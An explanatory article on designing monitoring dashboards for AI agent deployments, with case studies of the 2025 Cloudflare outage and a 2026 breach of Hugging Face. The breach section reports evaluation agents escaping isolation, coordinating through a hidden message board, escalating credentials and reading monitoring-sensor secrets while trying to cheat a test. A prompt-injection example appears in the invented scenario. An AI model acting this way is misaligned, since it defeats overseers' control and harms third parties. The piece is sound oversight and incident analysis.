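# Monitoring dashboards for AI systems that span many tools, permissions and data flows

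## What a monitoring dashboard has to show

A monitoring dashboard shows people the state of a system while it runs. Power stations, airlines and data centres have used dashboards for decades, usually with a separate panel showing each component's health as a light or a number. Companies now need them for AI agents too, but one deployment may combine several agents, dozens of tools, many access grants and settings that change by the hour, and the combination can be dangerous even when every panel looks fine. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries write that the risks often come from "interactions between components rather than isolated flaws", and that logs covering one component at a time rarely give full visibility.

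### An agent and its surroundings

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. A *tool* is anything the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as email, a database or a code runner. The model itself only produces text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, allow a call to a model to result in either a response or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then answers or requests another tool, and this loop may repeat dozens of times before a customer gets a reply.

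In this invented example, a company sells washing machines online and runs a support assistant with four tools. The assistant reads and sends email, but every reply waits in a queue until a staff member approves it. It can open only the record of the customer whose message it is handling. It can search the web for manuals, but the search tool accepts only a model number, so customer details can't leave that way. It also writes short notes on each case to a shared store, where a second agent reads them before paying refunds to the card on file. The *operator* is the person responsible for watching this system and stepping in when needed.

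The *permission state* is the list of all access rights in force at a given moment, with their holders and expiry times. This list can mislead because an agent can hold the same right through several routes. Suppose the company withdraws the assistant's own right to open customer records, but the assistant still belongs to a "support staff" group that has the same right. The assistant can then still open the records. A dashboard therefore has to show the *effective permission*, which is what all grants, denials, group memberships and delegations together allow an agent or person to do. Some systems keep access open through other routes by design. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, VERA, in which access to a shared agent survives a revocation as long as one independent authorisation path remains valid.

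An agent's effective permissions also tend to be larger than anyone planned. On the code-hosting service GitHub, one common type of access token gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for finding and calling tools. An agent that logs in to such a server gains every tool on it, with no separate check for each (*AI Identity*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the general pattern authority drift, in which the effective permission at a tool becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lived than the authority someone granted at the start of the task.

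The notes store makes the refund agent depend on the assistant, since a wrong note can lead to a wrong refund days later. A *dependency* is any link through which the state of one component affects another. Shared credentials and services also create dependencies. The store also creates a *data flow*, a path by which information can move from a source, through agents and tools, to a destination. The refund agent doesn't have permission to open customer records, but it reads whatever the assistant copies from them into a note.

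Settings and permissions change over time. A *temporary configuration change* is a change someone makes to a setting for a limited purpose or time, such as disabling a safeguard, granting emergency access or starting a partial rollout. Many such changes are good practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that agents get access to sensitive systems only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts. Permissions then change with every task, so a list of them may be out of date within an hour.

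Operators follow an agent's work through a *trace*, the time-ordered record of its steps, tool calls and results. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a scheme that records each call to an agent, a model or a tool as one timed step. The assistant's trace might show it reading the message, opening the record, looking up the manual, writing a note and sending the reply. Whether a trace exists depends on *monitoring coverage*, meaning which components the company records and whether alerts about them reach a person. Coverage can be partial for good reasons. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, always sends usage figures to the dashboard, including how long each tool call took, but it sends the text of prompts and the contents of tool calls only for users who have opted in.

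### Activity, posture and change

An activity display shows what happened. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) found that most products for monitoring agents collect metrics, logs and traces, which puts them in this category. A posture display shows what is possible now, given the current permissions, settings and open data flows. The word "posture" comes from computer security, where NIST, the US standards institute, uses "security posture" for the security status of an organisation's networks, information and systems. A change display shows what differs from normal, so it needs a written record of what normal is.

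Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells activity and configuration records as separate products. CloudTrail records the calls that users make, with the caller, time and parameters, while Config records how each resource was set up at a point in time. Together they show what a resource looked like and who made the call to modify it. In an example from the AWS documentation, a company uses Config to check whether a certain user had permission to modify network settings on 1 January 2015. To display changes, a dashboard also needs to compare the present record with an approved one.

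Only the activity display can show whether the support assistant emailed anyone's payment history to an outside address this afternoon. The posture display may show that the assistant could have done so, and the change display may show that its permission to do so is new.

An operator needs the posture display to see whether the assistant could currently send out a payment history if someone tricked it into trying. The activity display can't show this, because a permission that nobody has used leaves no trace. Permissions usually go unused. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts in which the holders used only 1% of their permissions. The change display also misses the permission if it has existed since launch, because nothing has departed from normal.

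Suppose the posture display shows that the approval queue for email is off. The display doesn't show whether the company always runs it that way or somebody switched it off an hour ago. The activity log may contain the switch, but a log entry doesn't show whether the edit moved the setting away from its approved value or back to it. Seeing that requires the change display, which compares the setting with the baseline.

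### Hazardous combined states

On a Thursday, the invented company recalls one of its machines and receives a flood of messages. At 10:00 the support manager turns off the approval queue for 24 hours so that replies go out at once. At 14:00 the accounts team gives the assistant access to every customer record until Friday evening, to look for duplicate accounts. Both changes have a reason, an owner and an end time. If only the queue were off, the assistant could at worst send out the one record it was working on, a risk the company has accepted for a day. If only the access were wider, a member of staff would still read each email before it was sent. But the two changes overlap for 20 hours, from Thursday 14:00 to Friday 10:00. During that time, a stranger can send a message with hidden instructions for the assistant, an attack known as prompt injection, and the assistant may email out the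 whole customer table without anyone checking it first.

A *hazardous combined state* is a set of two or more conditions, each acceptable alone, that together make serious harm possible. Let H(S) mean that serious harm is possible when the conditions in the set S hold and the other conditions under review do not. S is a hazardous combined state if it has at least two members, H(S) is true, and H is false for each member alone. It also helps to drop any condition whose removal leaves the harm possible, so that S doesn't include irrelevant conditions.

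The word "possible" also needs a definition. The *STPA Handbook*, a 2018 guide to safety analysis by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss "together with a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". A loss is anything the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, including leaked information. The stranger's email is part of the environment because the company cannot stop people from writing to it, though it can control its queue and its access grants. So the state is hazardous from 14:00 on Thursday even if nobody ever sends such an email. The handbook also excludes states that a system must be in to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is not a hazard, because aircraft exist to fly. By the same rule, an assistant is not in a hazardous state just because it can read records and send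 email, since a support assistant needs both abilities.

If a single component fails, such as the notes store crashing, its panel turns red. On the Thursday, however, nothing is broken. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although those in the real aircraft did not. The simulator left out the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so pilots pressed the pedals longer and harder than they needed to. Strengthening the pedals would not have addressed the cause, which was how the software and the pilots interacted.

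It is also not a cascade, which Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, describe as a domino chain where the malfunction of one component triggers unexpected changes in others. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) that would also apply to the notes store, an out-of-date memory record at step 3 of an agent's work shows up as a failure at step 18. An investigator can trace a cascade back through its steps. Here, the manager's decision about the queue did not cause the accounts team's request, and the two would be just as dangerous in reverse order.

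The third thing to keep apart is a sequence of harmful actions. In an attack, a trace would record the assistant reading the message, opening thousands of records and sending an email. By then the loss is already happening, whereas the combined state appears earlier, while the operator still has time to act. A hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, similar to the invented assistant, contains all of these. An agent that sorts support tickets has had broad access since start-up, relies on old, stored authorisation decisions, and runs in an environment with weak separation between agents. An attacker compromises a scheduling component (a fault), then moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds (a sequence). The broad access, stored decisions and weak separation (the combined state) were all there before the attacker arrived.

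### Too many combinations to check by hand

Checking every combination of conditions by hand would take a team too long. If the company lists 40 conditions that can each be on or off, a modest number given that one GitHub token opens about 40 tools, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. At a minute each, the pairs would take 13 hours and the triples another 165, or roughly four working weeks. Adding one more condition, such as a new tool, would add 40 pairs and 780 triples. Checking only pairs isn't safe, because a leak can depend on three conditions. The Thursday leak needed two, but it would have needed three if the company had also kept a filter that blocks bulk data in outgoing mail.

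Most of these combinations are harmless. For example, web search can be on while the notes store makes its backup without causing a problem. So a dashboard cannot just flag every combination it finds. If 20 of the 40 conditions are on at once, 190 pairs are active, and perhaps only one of them matters. Someone has to decide beforehand which combinations deserve a warning, through a hazard analysis of the deployment or automatic checks on its data flows.

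### Two ways a display can fail

The information may be missing. At the invented company, the switch for the approval queue might be on an administration page of the email system that the dashboard never reads. Real platforms have larger gaps. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) finds that Agentverse, a service that hosts agents, has no trace of an agent's steps across services, no searchable log history and no alerts on unexpected behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that tools may act outside what a system monitors.

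The information can also be on the dashboard without anyone putting it together. The company's dashboard might show the queue on an email tab and the wider access on a permissions tab. The support manager might look at one and the accounts team at the other. Agent records are prone to this problem. *AI Identity* describes tool calls scattered across separate logs, with no single trail from a user's request to the calls it produced.

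Failing to connect the available data is a problem much older than AI. Woods, Patterson and Roth (1998) wrote in *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* that most accident investigations contain some version of the finding that all the necessary data was available, but "No one could assemble the separate bits". When lightning struck the Apollo 12 spacecraft, every alarm light came on in mission control, and one controller recalled that the lights were no help at all. Yet people can be very good at spotting what matters in a display. In 1977 the radio astronomer Jerry Ehman picked out six characters on a crude printout of numbers and letters and wrote "Wow!" beside them. The printout gave each radio channel its own column and coded each signal by its strength above the background, and Ehman knew what an unusual one would look like. Researchers can test whether operators of AI agents do as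 well with their own displays. Recording more data solves the problem when a company lacks the facts it needs, but it can make matters worse when operators have the facts and fail to connect them, because they then have more to search through.

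## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a database change at Cloudflare caused an outage, and the company's engineers spent two hours looking for the cause. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, blocking attacks and storing copies of pages close to readers. When it fails, the sites that rely on it fail too. Gergely, in *Cloudflare takes down half the internet*, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Uber and X among the affected services. No AI agent was involved, but the outage is a well-documented case of individually harmless conditions combining to break a machine-learning system while its operators suspected something else.

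### From a permission to a crash

The company's chief executive published a detailed account that evening, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). It describes Bot Management, a system that uses a machine-learning model to score every request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. Websites use the scores to decide which bots to let in. The model's inputs are individual traits of a request, called "features", and a feature file lists them. Because attackers change their methods quickly, a database query builds a new copy of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine on the network.

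The query runs on ClickHouse, database software that splits a table across many machines. The pieces sit in a database named "r0", and users normally reach them through a combined table in a database named "default". Users could therefore already read the pieces, but a request for a list of columns returned only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC Cloudflare began to make the access to "r0" explicit, so that these lists would include its columns too. It made the change so that queries could run under users' own accounts instead of one shared account, which would let Cloudflare set limits for each user and stop one bad query from affecting everyone.

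The query behind the feature file requested a table's columns using the table's name, without specifying a database. That had been safe while the query returned only columns from "default". After the change, it also returned the same columns from "r0", and the duplicates went into the file as extra features.

Every request to Cloudflare passes through a program called the core proxy. To run faster, the proxy sets aside memory in advance for up to 200 features, and Cloudflare was using about 60. Prince writes that the rows more than doubled, but doubling 60 gives only 120, and he doesn't explain how the file got past 200. When it did, the check on the limit produced an error that the surrounding code couldn't handle. The proxy crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

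This fits the definition of a hazardous combined state. The explicit access would have done no harm if the query had named its database. The query had worked under the old permissions, and the unhandled error didn't matter while the file stayed at around 60 rows. The new access mattered because it changed a list that another program relied on. A posture display of who could read which data would have helped little, since the users could already read the data in "r0".

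### What the operators saw

Prince's timeline shows how long each stage of the response took.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the database access change |
| 11:20 or 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:32 | Engineers begin to investigate by hand |
| 11:35 | They open an incident call |
| 13:05 | They move two affected services onto an older proxy, and errors fall |
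| 13:37 | Confident that the feature file is the trigger, they work on restoring an old copy |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and spread of new files |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most services recover |
| 17:06 | All services run normally |

Prince gives two start times for the outage, 11:20 in the text and 11:28 in the timeline. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30. By Prince's times, the outage began 15 to 23 minutes after the access change, long enough for the two events to look unrelated.

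The engineers first noticed slow responses from Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products use. They spent the first hour and a half trying to restore it to normal with measures such as redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. But Workers KV was failing only because it depended on the proxy.

### Why the symptoms pointed to an attack

Engineers often roll out a change to part of a system first to contain any fault. If a bad update reaches a tenth of the servers, only that tenth fails, which helps engineers identify the update as the cause. Cloudflare was updating its database machines gradually, but each file they produced went to the entire network. The whole network failed when the query that generated the file ran on an updated machine, and recovered if the next query ran on an old one.

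If half the database machines have the update and each query runs on a random machine, each file has a 0.5 chance of being bad. The query makes six files in half an hour. The chance that all six are good is 0.5^6, or 1 in 64, and the chance that all six are bad is the same. The chance of getting both kinds is therefore 1 − 2(0.5^6), or about 97%. On average, the network would switch between working and failing two and a half times in that half hour. Even with 90% of the machines updated, the chance of getting both kinds is still 1 − 0.9^6 − 0.1^6, or about 47%. The failure becomes constant only when every machine has the update, as eventually happened.

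Prince calls this recovery and relapse very unusual for an internal error. But an attacker can stop and start at will, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large floods of traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. In the incident chat, engineers worried that these attacks had resumed.

Then Cloudflare's public status page went down. The company hosts this page entirely outside its own network so that it stays up during a network outage. This made the failure more alarming, because a fault inside Cloudflare shouldn't have affected the page, while an attacker could have targeted both the page and the network. The timing turned out to be a coincidence. Prince doesn't give the cause of the page's failure, but Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that its error message mentioned CloudFront, an Amazon service, which suggests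 that Amazon was hosting the page.

Surfing Complexity also notes that skilled operators often diagnose a fault from the shape of a single graph because they have seen that shape before. This kind of pattern recognition succeeded with Jerry Ehman's radio signal, but it misled the operators at Cloudflare because a new kind of failure looked like their most recent one.

### A failure without errors

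Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both versions received the bad files. Only the new one crashed. The old one kept serving pages without errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites on the old version with rules to block bots would have turned away many human visitors, while those that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

A graph of server errors can't show this failure, because the old proxy returned no errors. An operator would need a graph of the scores themselves, which would have shown the usual spread collapse to a single value. The same applies to any model whose output feeds an automatic decision, because the model can give worthless answers without raising the error count.

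### Dashboards that fail with the system

Cloudflare customers use a dashboard to monitor their sites and change settings. Most of the dashboard kept working during the outage, but its login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which was down. Customers who weren't already logged in were mostly shut out from 11:30 to 13:10. The dashboard became hard to access again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main repair, because a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed it.

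Staff had a similar problem. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products. The company's recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), published that December, says these products kept team members from tools they needed for the repair. Some internal systems had also gone down with the network. Cloudflare calls these circular dependencies because the repair depended on systems that had failed.

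The debugging systems also slowed down the responses that were still getting through. They automatically attach extra information to every unhandled error, and with so many errors this used a lot of processing power. Entropic Thoughts' *Questions for Cloudflare* asks whether that information reached the operators or ended up somewhere nobody looks.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *Downdetector and the real cost of no upstream dependencies* reports that Downdetector, a website where people check whether other services are down, was also unavailable because it relied on Cloudflare. Hosting a monitor elsewhere avoids this problem, but the status page's failure shows that an independent monitor can break on its own and mislead people. Operators therefore need a quick way to check the monitor's health, such as a link to its host's status.

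Workarounds adopted during an outage can also create risks that outlast it. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for companies that had worked around the Cloudflare outage, including whether anyone had set up new services or tunnels "just for now" and whether there was a plan to undo them. A display of temporary states, like those that nuclear plants use for equipment out of service, would keep such workarounds visible.

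### Would a better display have helped?

A perfect display linking the 11:05 permission change to the feature file could have shortened the outage by at most 126 minutes. The main repair came at 14:30, 179 minutes after the first automated detection at 11:31. The engineers took 126 of those minutes to become confident that the file had triggered the outage and spent the other 53 on the repair.

Entropic Thoughts argues for better displays. The operators could already copy an older feature file into place, which was the control they needed, but they didn't know what was going on and so couldn't use it. Yet the fixes in Prince's account are mostly added controls, such as more switches for turning features off, with little about helping operators understand the system.

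A second outage gives some support to this view. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare engineers turned off an internal testing tool, and the change reached the whole network within seconds. It exposed a long-standing bug in the old proxy, and sites carrying about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic began to return errors. Automated alerts went off at 08:50 and the engineers reversed the change 21 minutes later, at 09:11, according to Cloudflare (2025). In November, it took 173 minutes from first detection to stop the bad files. The operators in December knew what they had just changed, but the errors also started almost at once and stayed constant, the status page wasn't a distraction, and everyone remembered November, so the comparison can't show which of these made the response faster.

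The harder problem is the number of changes. In a plain list, the permission change would have been one routine entry among hundreds. Cloudflare manages its servers with a tool named Salt, and Cloudflare's *Finding the grain of sand in a heap of Salt* (2025), published five days before the outage, mentions peaks of hundreds of changes in 15 minutes. Even at 200 per 15 minutes, an engineer who started looking at 11:32 and read back to 11:05 would have faced 360 entries. There are also code changes. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* (2026) reports about 5,600 proposed code changes a week before a recent rise to over 8,700, or about 800 a day rising to more than 1,200. The feature file alone changes 288 times a day.

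The display would have to filter the list by following dependencies. Cloudflare already has some of the data for this, since its internal catalogue covers 2,055 services and 277 ClickHouse tables and maps which services rely on which databases. But an engineer starting from Workers KV would have had to trace the problem through the proxy, Bot Management, the feature file and the query to reach the permission, and each step would have added other recent changes to check. The map would also need to record that the query relied on a list containing only "default", an assumption that nobody had written into the query.

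The Salt post describes a real tool of roughly this kind. When a server update fails, the tool finds the first failure and the last success before it, then searches the code changes in between for any that touched the relevant files. Cloudflare extended it to examine several data centres at once and reports that this cut the time to debug and fix such failures by just over 5%. A 5% cut to the 126 minutes of searching in November would have saved about six minutes. But Salt failures are routine, and a tool might save more time on an unfamiliar fault.

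The display might also save no time. Feature files came out every five minutes, and errors started 15 to 23 minutes after the access change at 11:05, so several good files probably came out in between. A search from the last good file to the first bad one would have started after the change and missed it. The search would have succeeded only if the display also recorded when the rollout reached each database machine.

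A simpler display might have worked better. The crash message mentioned neither the feature file nor the limit. Gergely argues that logging the error properly, with alerts for sudden rises, would have saved an hour or two. This estimate is an opinion, but it is within the 126-minute ceiling. Operators could also have had a graph of the number of features in each file, with a line at 200. The count would have been above the line whenever the network failed and back at about 60 whenever it recovered. An unrelated measure that was equally likely to be high or low would have only a 1 in 64 chance of matching six files in a row. Operators could then have traced the on-and-off pattern, which had suggested an attack, to the file without knowing about the permission.

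All of these proposals, including the last one, benefit from hindsight, because anyone designing a display after the outage knows which number to put on it. Surfing Complexity warns against judging the people involved from outside, because their decisions made sense given what they knew. Entropic Thoughts replies that the lack of information for operators took only 20 minutes to spot, and that STPA, the safety analysis method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, can find such gaps before an accident. That is a fair answer about the general weakness, but it doesn't show that designers would have chosen this file from the thousands of things they could plot. The evidence suggests that a display would have saved some of the two hours, most plausibly by showing the file's size or a clear error rather than the permission change.

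### What Cloudflare has changed

Most of Cloudflare's fixes make a quick diagnosis less important. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), published on 1 May, describes Snapstone, a system that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors for problems and reverses the changes automatically. Before the outage, Cloudflare did this for new software but sent configuration changes everywhere at once. If the proxy receives a feature file it can't read, it now keeps using the previous file, or lets traffic through without one if there is no previous file. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it.

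New engineering rules also prohibit the coding shortcut that turned the error into a crash and require services to check the data they receive. An AI reviewer enforces the company's rules and has withheld approval from almost 16,000 code changes, according to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. A related reviewer has checked more than 200 incident reports for gaps, including missing details of the signals that first revealed a problem.

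Cloudflare also changed what its operators can see and reach. It built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. It now requires a company-wide log of changes, though the May post gives no figures on whether the log helps engineers find faults faster. In August it rebuilt the status page and added a notification system that runs outside its own network (Cloudflare, 2026).

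The customer dashboard can still fail by itself. Albeu's *Cloudflare rikthen funksionimin e panelit të administrimit përpara Black Friday* reports that on 26 November 2026 a fault kept a limited number of customers out of the dashboard while the network and its protections kept running. Those customers had trouble changing their traffic and security settings as shops were finishing preparations for Black Friday.

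## The warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Cloudflare's engineers spent most of their outage looking for the cause and repaired the network within an hour of finding it. On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traced a security alert to a test of AI agents and let the activity continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

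OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. Many agents found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR, an outside evaluator, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they used, about 700 of which joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

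METR's investigators did not examine how OpenAI responded. OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check key findings, but the record of who saw which warning and what they decided comes from OpenAI itself.

### Three conditions at once

OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure everything the models could do. It left out the filters that block dangerous requests, the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI repeated this temporary configuration change for every new run. It also uses chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published on the same day as the technical report, that these monitors did not run on the evaluations.

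The second condition, in the permission state, was that many workloads shared one credential to fetch software components. The credential was supposed to give them ordinary user access, but on 26 June agents exploited an unknown flaw to turn it into administrator access. Their effective permissions were then much broader than any list of grants would have shown. A shared credential also makes logs harder to interpret, because the login alone doesn't show which agent used it.

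The third was a dependency on an internal software repository called Artifactory. Agents without internet access still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, which could itself download from the internet. This opened two unintended data flows, one from agent to agent and one from the agents to the outside world. METR notes that Artifactory doesn't separate different users' activity.

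The harm was possible without the shared credential. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, and on 8 July agents set up a new message board using only the access they needed to install packages. The credential was therefore not part of the hazardous combined state that led to the breach. It may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board existed.

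That leaves the missing safeguards and the repository. After the incident, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Removing the repository would have closed the route that the agents used. The agents also needed flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI didn't know about, so no dashboard could have listed them. But a posture display could still have shown that agents with reduced safeguards could reach a service with internet access. People would probably have ignored this warning, because the tests were normally designed this way and it would have appeared every time they ran.

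### Who saw what

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet against the rules | An internal team | None on record |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the research network | On-call responders | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The repository fails, and an alert follows | Incident responders | Take it offline and rebuild it |
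| 7 July | No new signal | Not stated | Resume the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI staff, as customers | Ask whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual calls to identity systems | Incident responders | Investigate, then stop the runs |

The May observation is the least documented. OpenAI doesn't name the team or describe what it did with the information.

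On 27 June something scanned many machines for open entry points. Responders linked the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents had held administrator rights over the repository since the previous evening, but responders seem to have learned this only in July.

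The agents used the repository so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating an alert found an unauthorised account and changes that only an administrator could make. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. The rebuild also cleared the message board, although OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage.

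Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI's timeline then lists no alert for eleven days, during which the whole attack on Hugging Face took place.

The 19 July alert, at 12:03 UTC, concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own network. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced four days earlier until 20 July.

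### The case that nobody had the whole picture

One explanation is that the facts were available but no display brought them together. The events of 5 July are the best evidence for this. A team had seen the message board about six weeks earlier, and on-call responders had seen it eight days earlier. Yet OpenAI writes that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. Those leaders knew the repository was compromised, and they repaired it. If they had also known that supposedly isolated agents had been cooperating through it since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would find another way to cooperate.

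They needed only a simple page for the repository, listing every past alert and observation that mentioned it. That page would have shown the May sighting, the June alert and the July outage together. Someone would have had to enter the May sighting, since it came from people and not from a monitoring tool. IANS, a security advisory firm, makes a similar recommendation in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). It recommends collecting logs centrally and comparing behaviour across agent runs, because some activity looks suspicious only when viewed together.

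In mid-July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held only part of the evidence, so neither company's internal dashboard could have matched it up. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and reported that the address of OpenAI's repository had turned up in its own investigation.

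Between 8 and 18 July, however, no monitor was reading the agents' recorded reasoning and actions, so there was little to join. OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably optimistic, because for its review of the incident the company had improved its monitors' ability to recognise exactly the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A system without that hindsight might have been slower. The estimate also doesn't cover whether staff would have stopped the run after being paged. On 27 June, they had received an alert and decided to let the run continue.

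### The case that nobody had a rule for stopping

The other explanation is that responders knew enough but had no rule requiring them to stop the run, or weren't sure they had the authority to. This fits 27 June much better than the first explanation. By the end of that investigation, the same people knew about the scanning, the test it came from, the message board and the use of the repository to move through the network. They had already connected these facts, so they didn't need a display to do it.

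Jake Williams, an IANS faculty member, makes a similar point about the days after the outage. Williams argues that the security team clearly knew agents were exploiting the repository but failed to add the monitoring that would have caught them doing it again, and calls this "nothing short of negligence". By then the responders had confirmed an administrator-level compromise and acted on it, but they had no condition for restarting, such as proof that agents could no longer communicate or get out.

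OpenAI's remedies also suggest that it accepts much of this explanation. It is drawing up triggers for escalation, including one for unauthorised coordination between agents, and is clarifying who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. The need to clarify this in August suggests that it was not fully clear in June. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it writes "should have".

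Still, nobody outside OpenAI knows why the on-call staff let the run continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the employees' reasoning. The staff may have lacked the authority to stop the run, since OpenAI writes only that they "advised" against the need to stop and doesn't identify who made the final decision. Or they may have had the authority and misjudged the danger. An agent scanning a network would be alarming in an office, but operators expect attacks in a test of hacking ability, so a responder could easily have taken the scanning as a sign that the test was working.

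If the June decision was a misjudgement, a better display might have helped even on 27 June. Responders who knew about the May sighting would have seen that the behaviour was a month old and had begun in a different kind of run, which makes it harder to dismiss as part of the test. The June decision is therefore good evidence that a rule was missing, but it does not rule out missing context. The same uncertainty appears in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, which alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escaping agents, in the words of CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

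### From an alert to a stopped run

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its chain-of-thought monitors flag something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers.

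The rule would have reversed the 27 June decision if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The responders had established that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert a false positive. They concluded that the activity didn't require a stop, but that conclusion is no longer enough to keep a run going.

On 19 July, the two half-hour limits would have led to a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. But the alert concerned unusual calls by accounts belonging to the repository, and OpenAI connected it with ExploitGym only later. A responder must know what "the relevant activity" is to pause it, so the display needs to link each alert to the runs that could have caused it. The responder also needs a control that works. OpenAI is building one that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task.

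The rule does not cover the decision on 7 July, when there was no alert to answer. That decision needed a restart check, in which a named person confirmed that each route the agents had used was closed and that someone was watching for new ones. OpenAI's plan to define who approves "restoration" covers naming that person, but not what they must confirm.

A later episode, if California's account is accurate, suggests that detection has improved faster than response. The state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its isolated environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the claim.

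OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern, because the monitor runs alongside the agent without holding it up. Stopping the agent then, even promptly, doesn't undo the action.

### Showing what is being monitored

From 8 to 18 July, OpenAI's responders received no alerts from chain-of-thought monitors on ExploitGym because it had none. A dashboard that listed only alerts would have looked the same if the agents had been behaving perfectly. Operators therefore also need to see what is being monitored, since this can change like any permission or setting.

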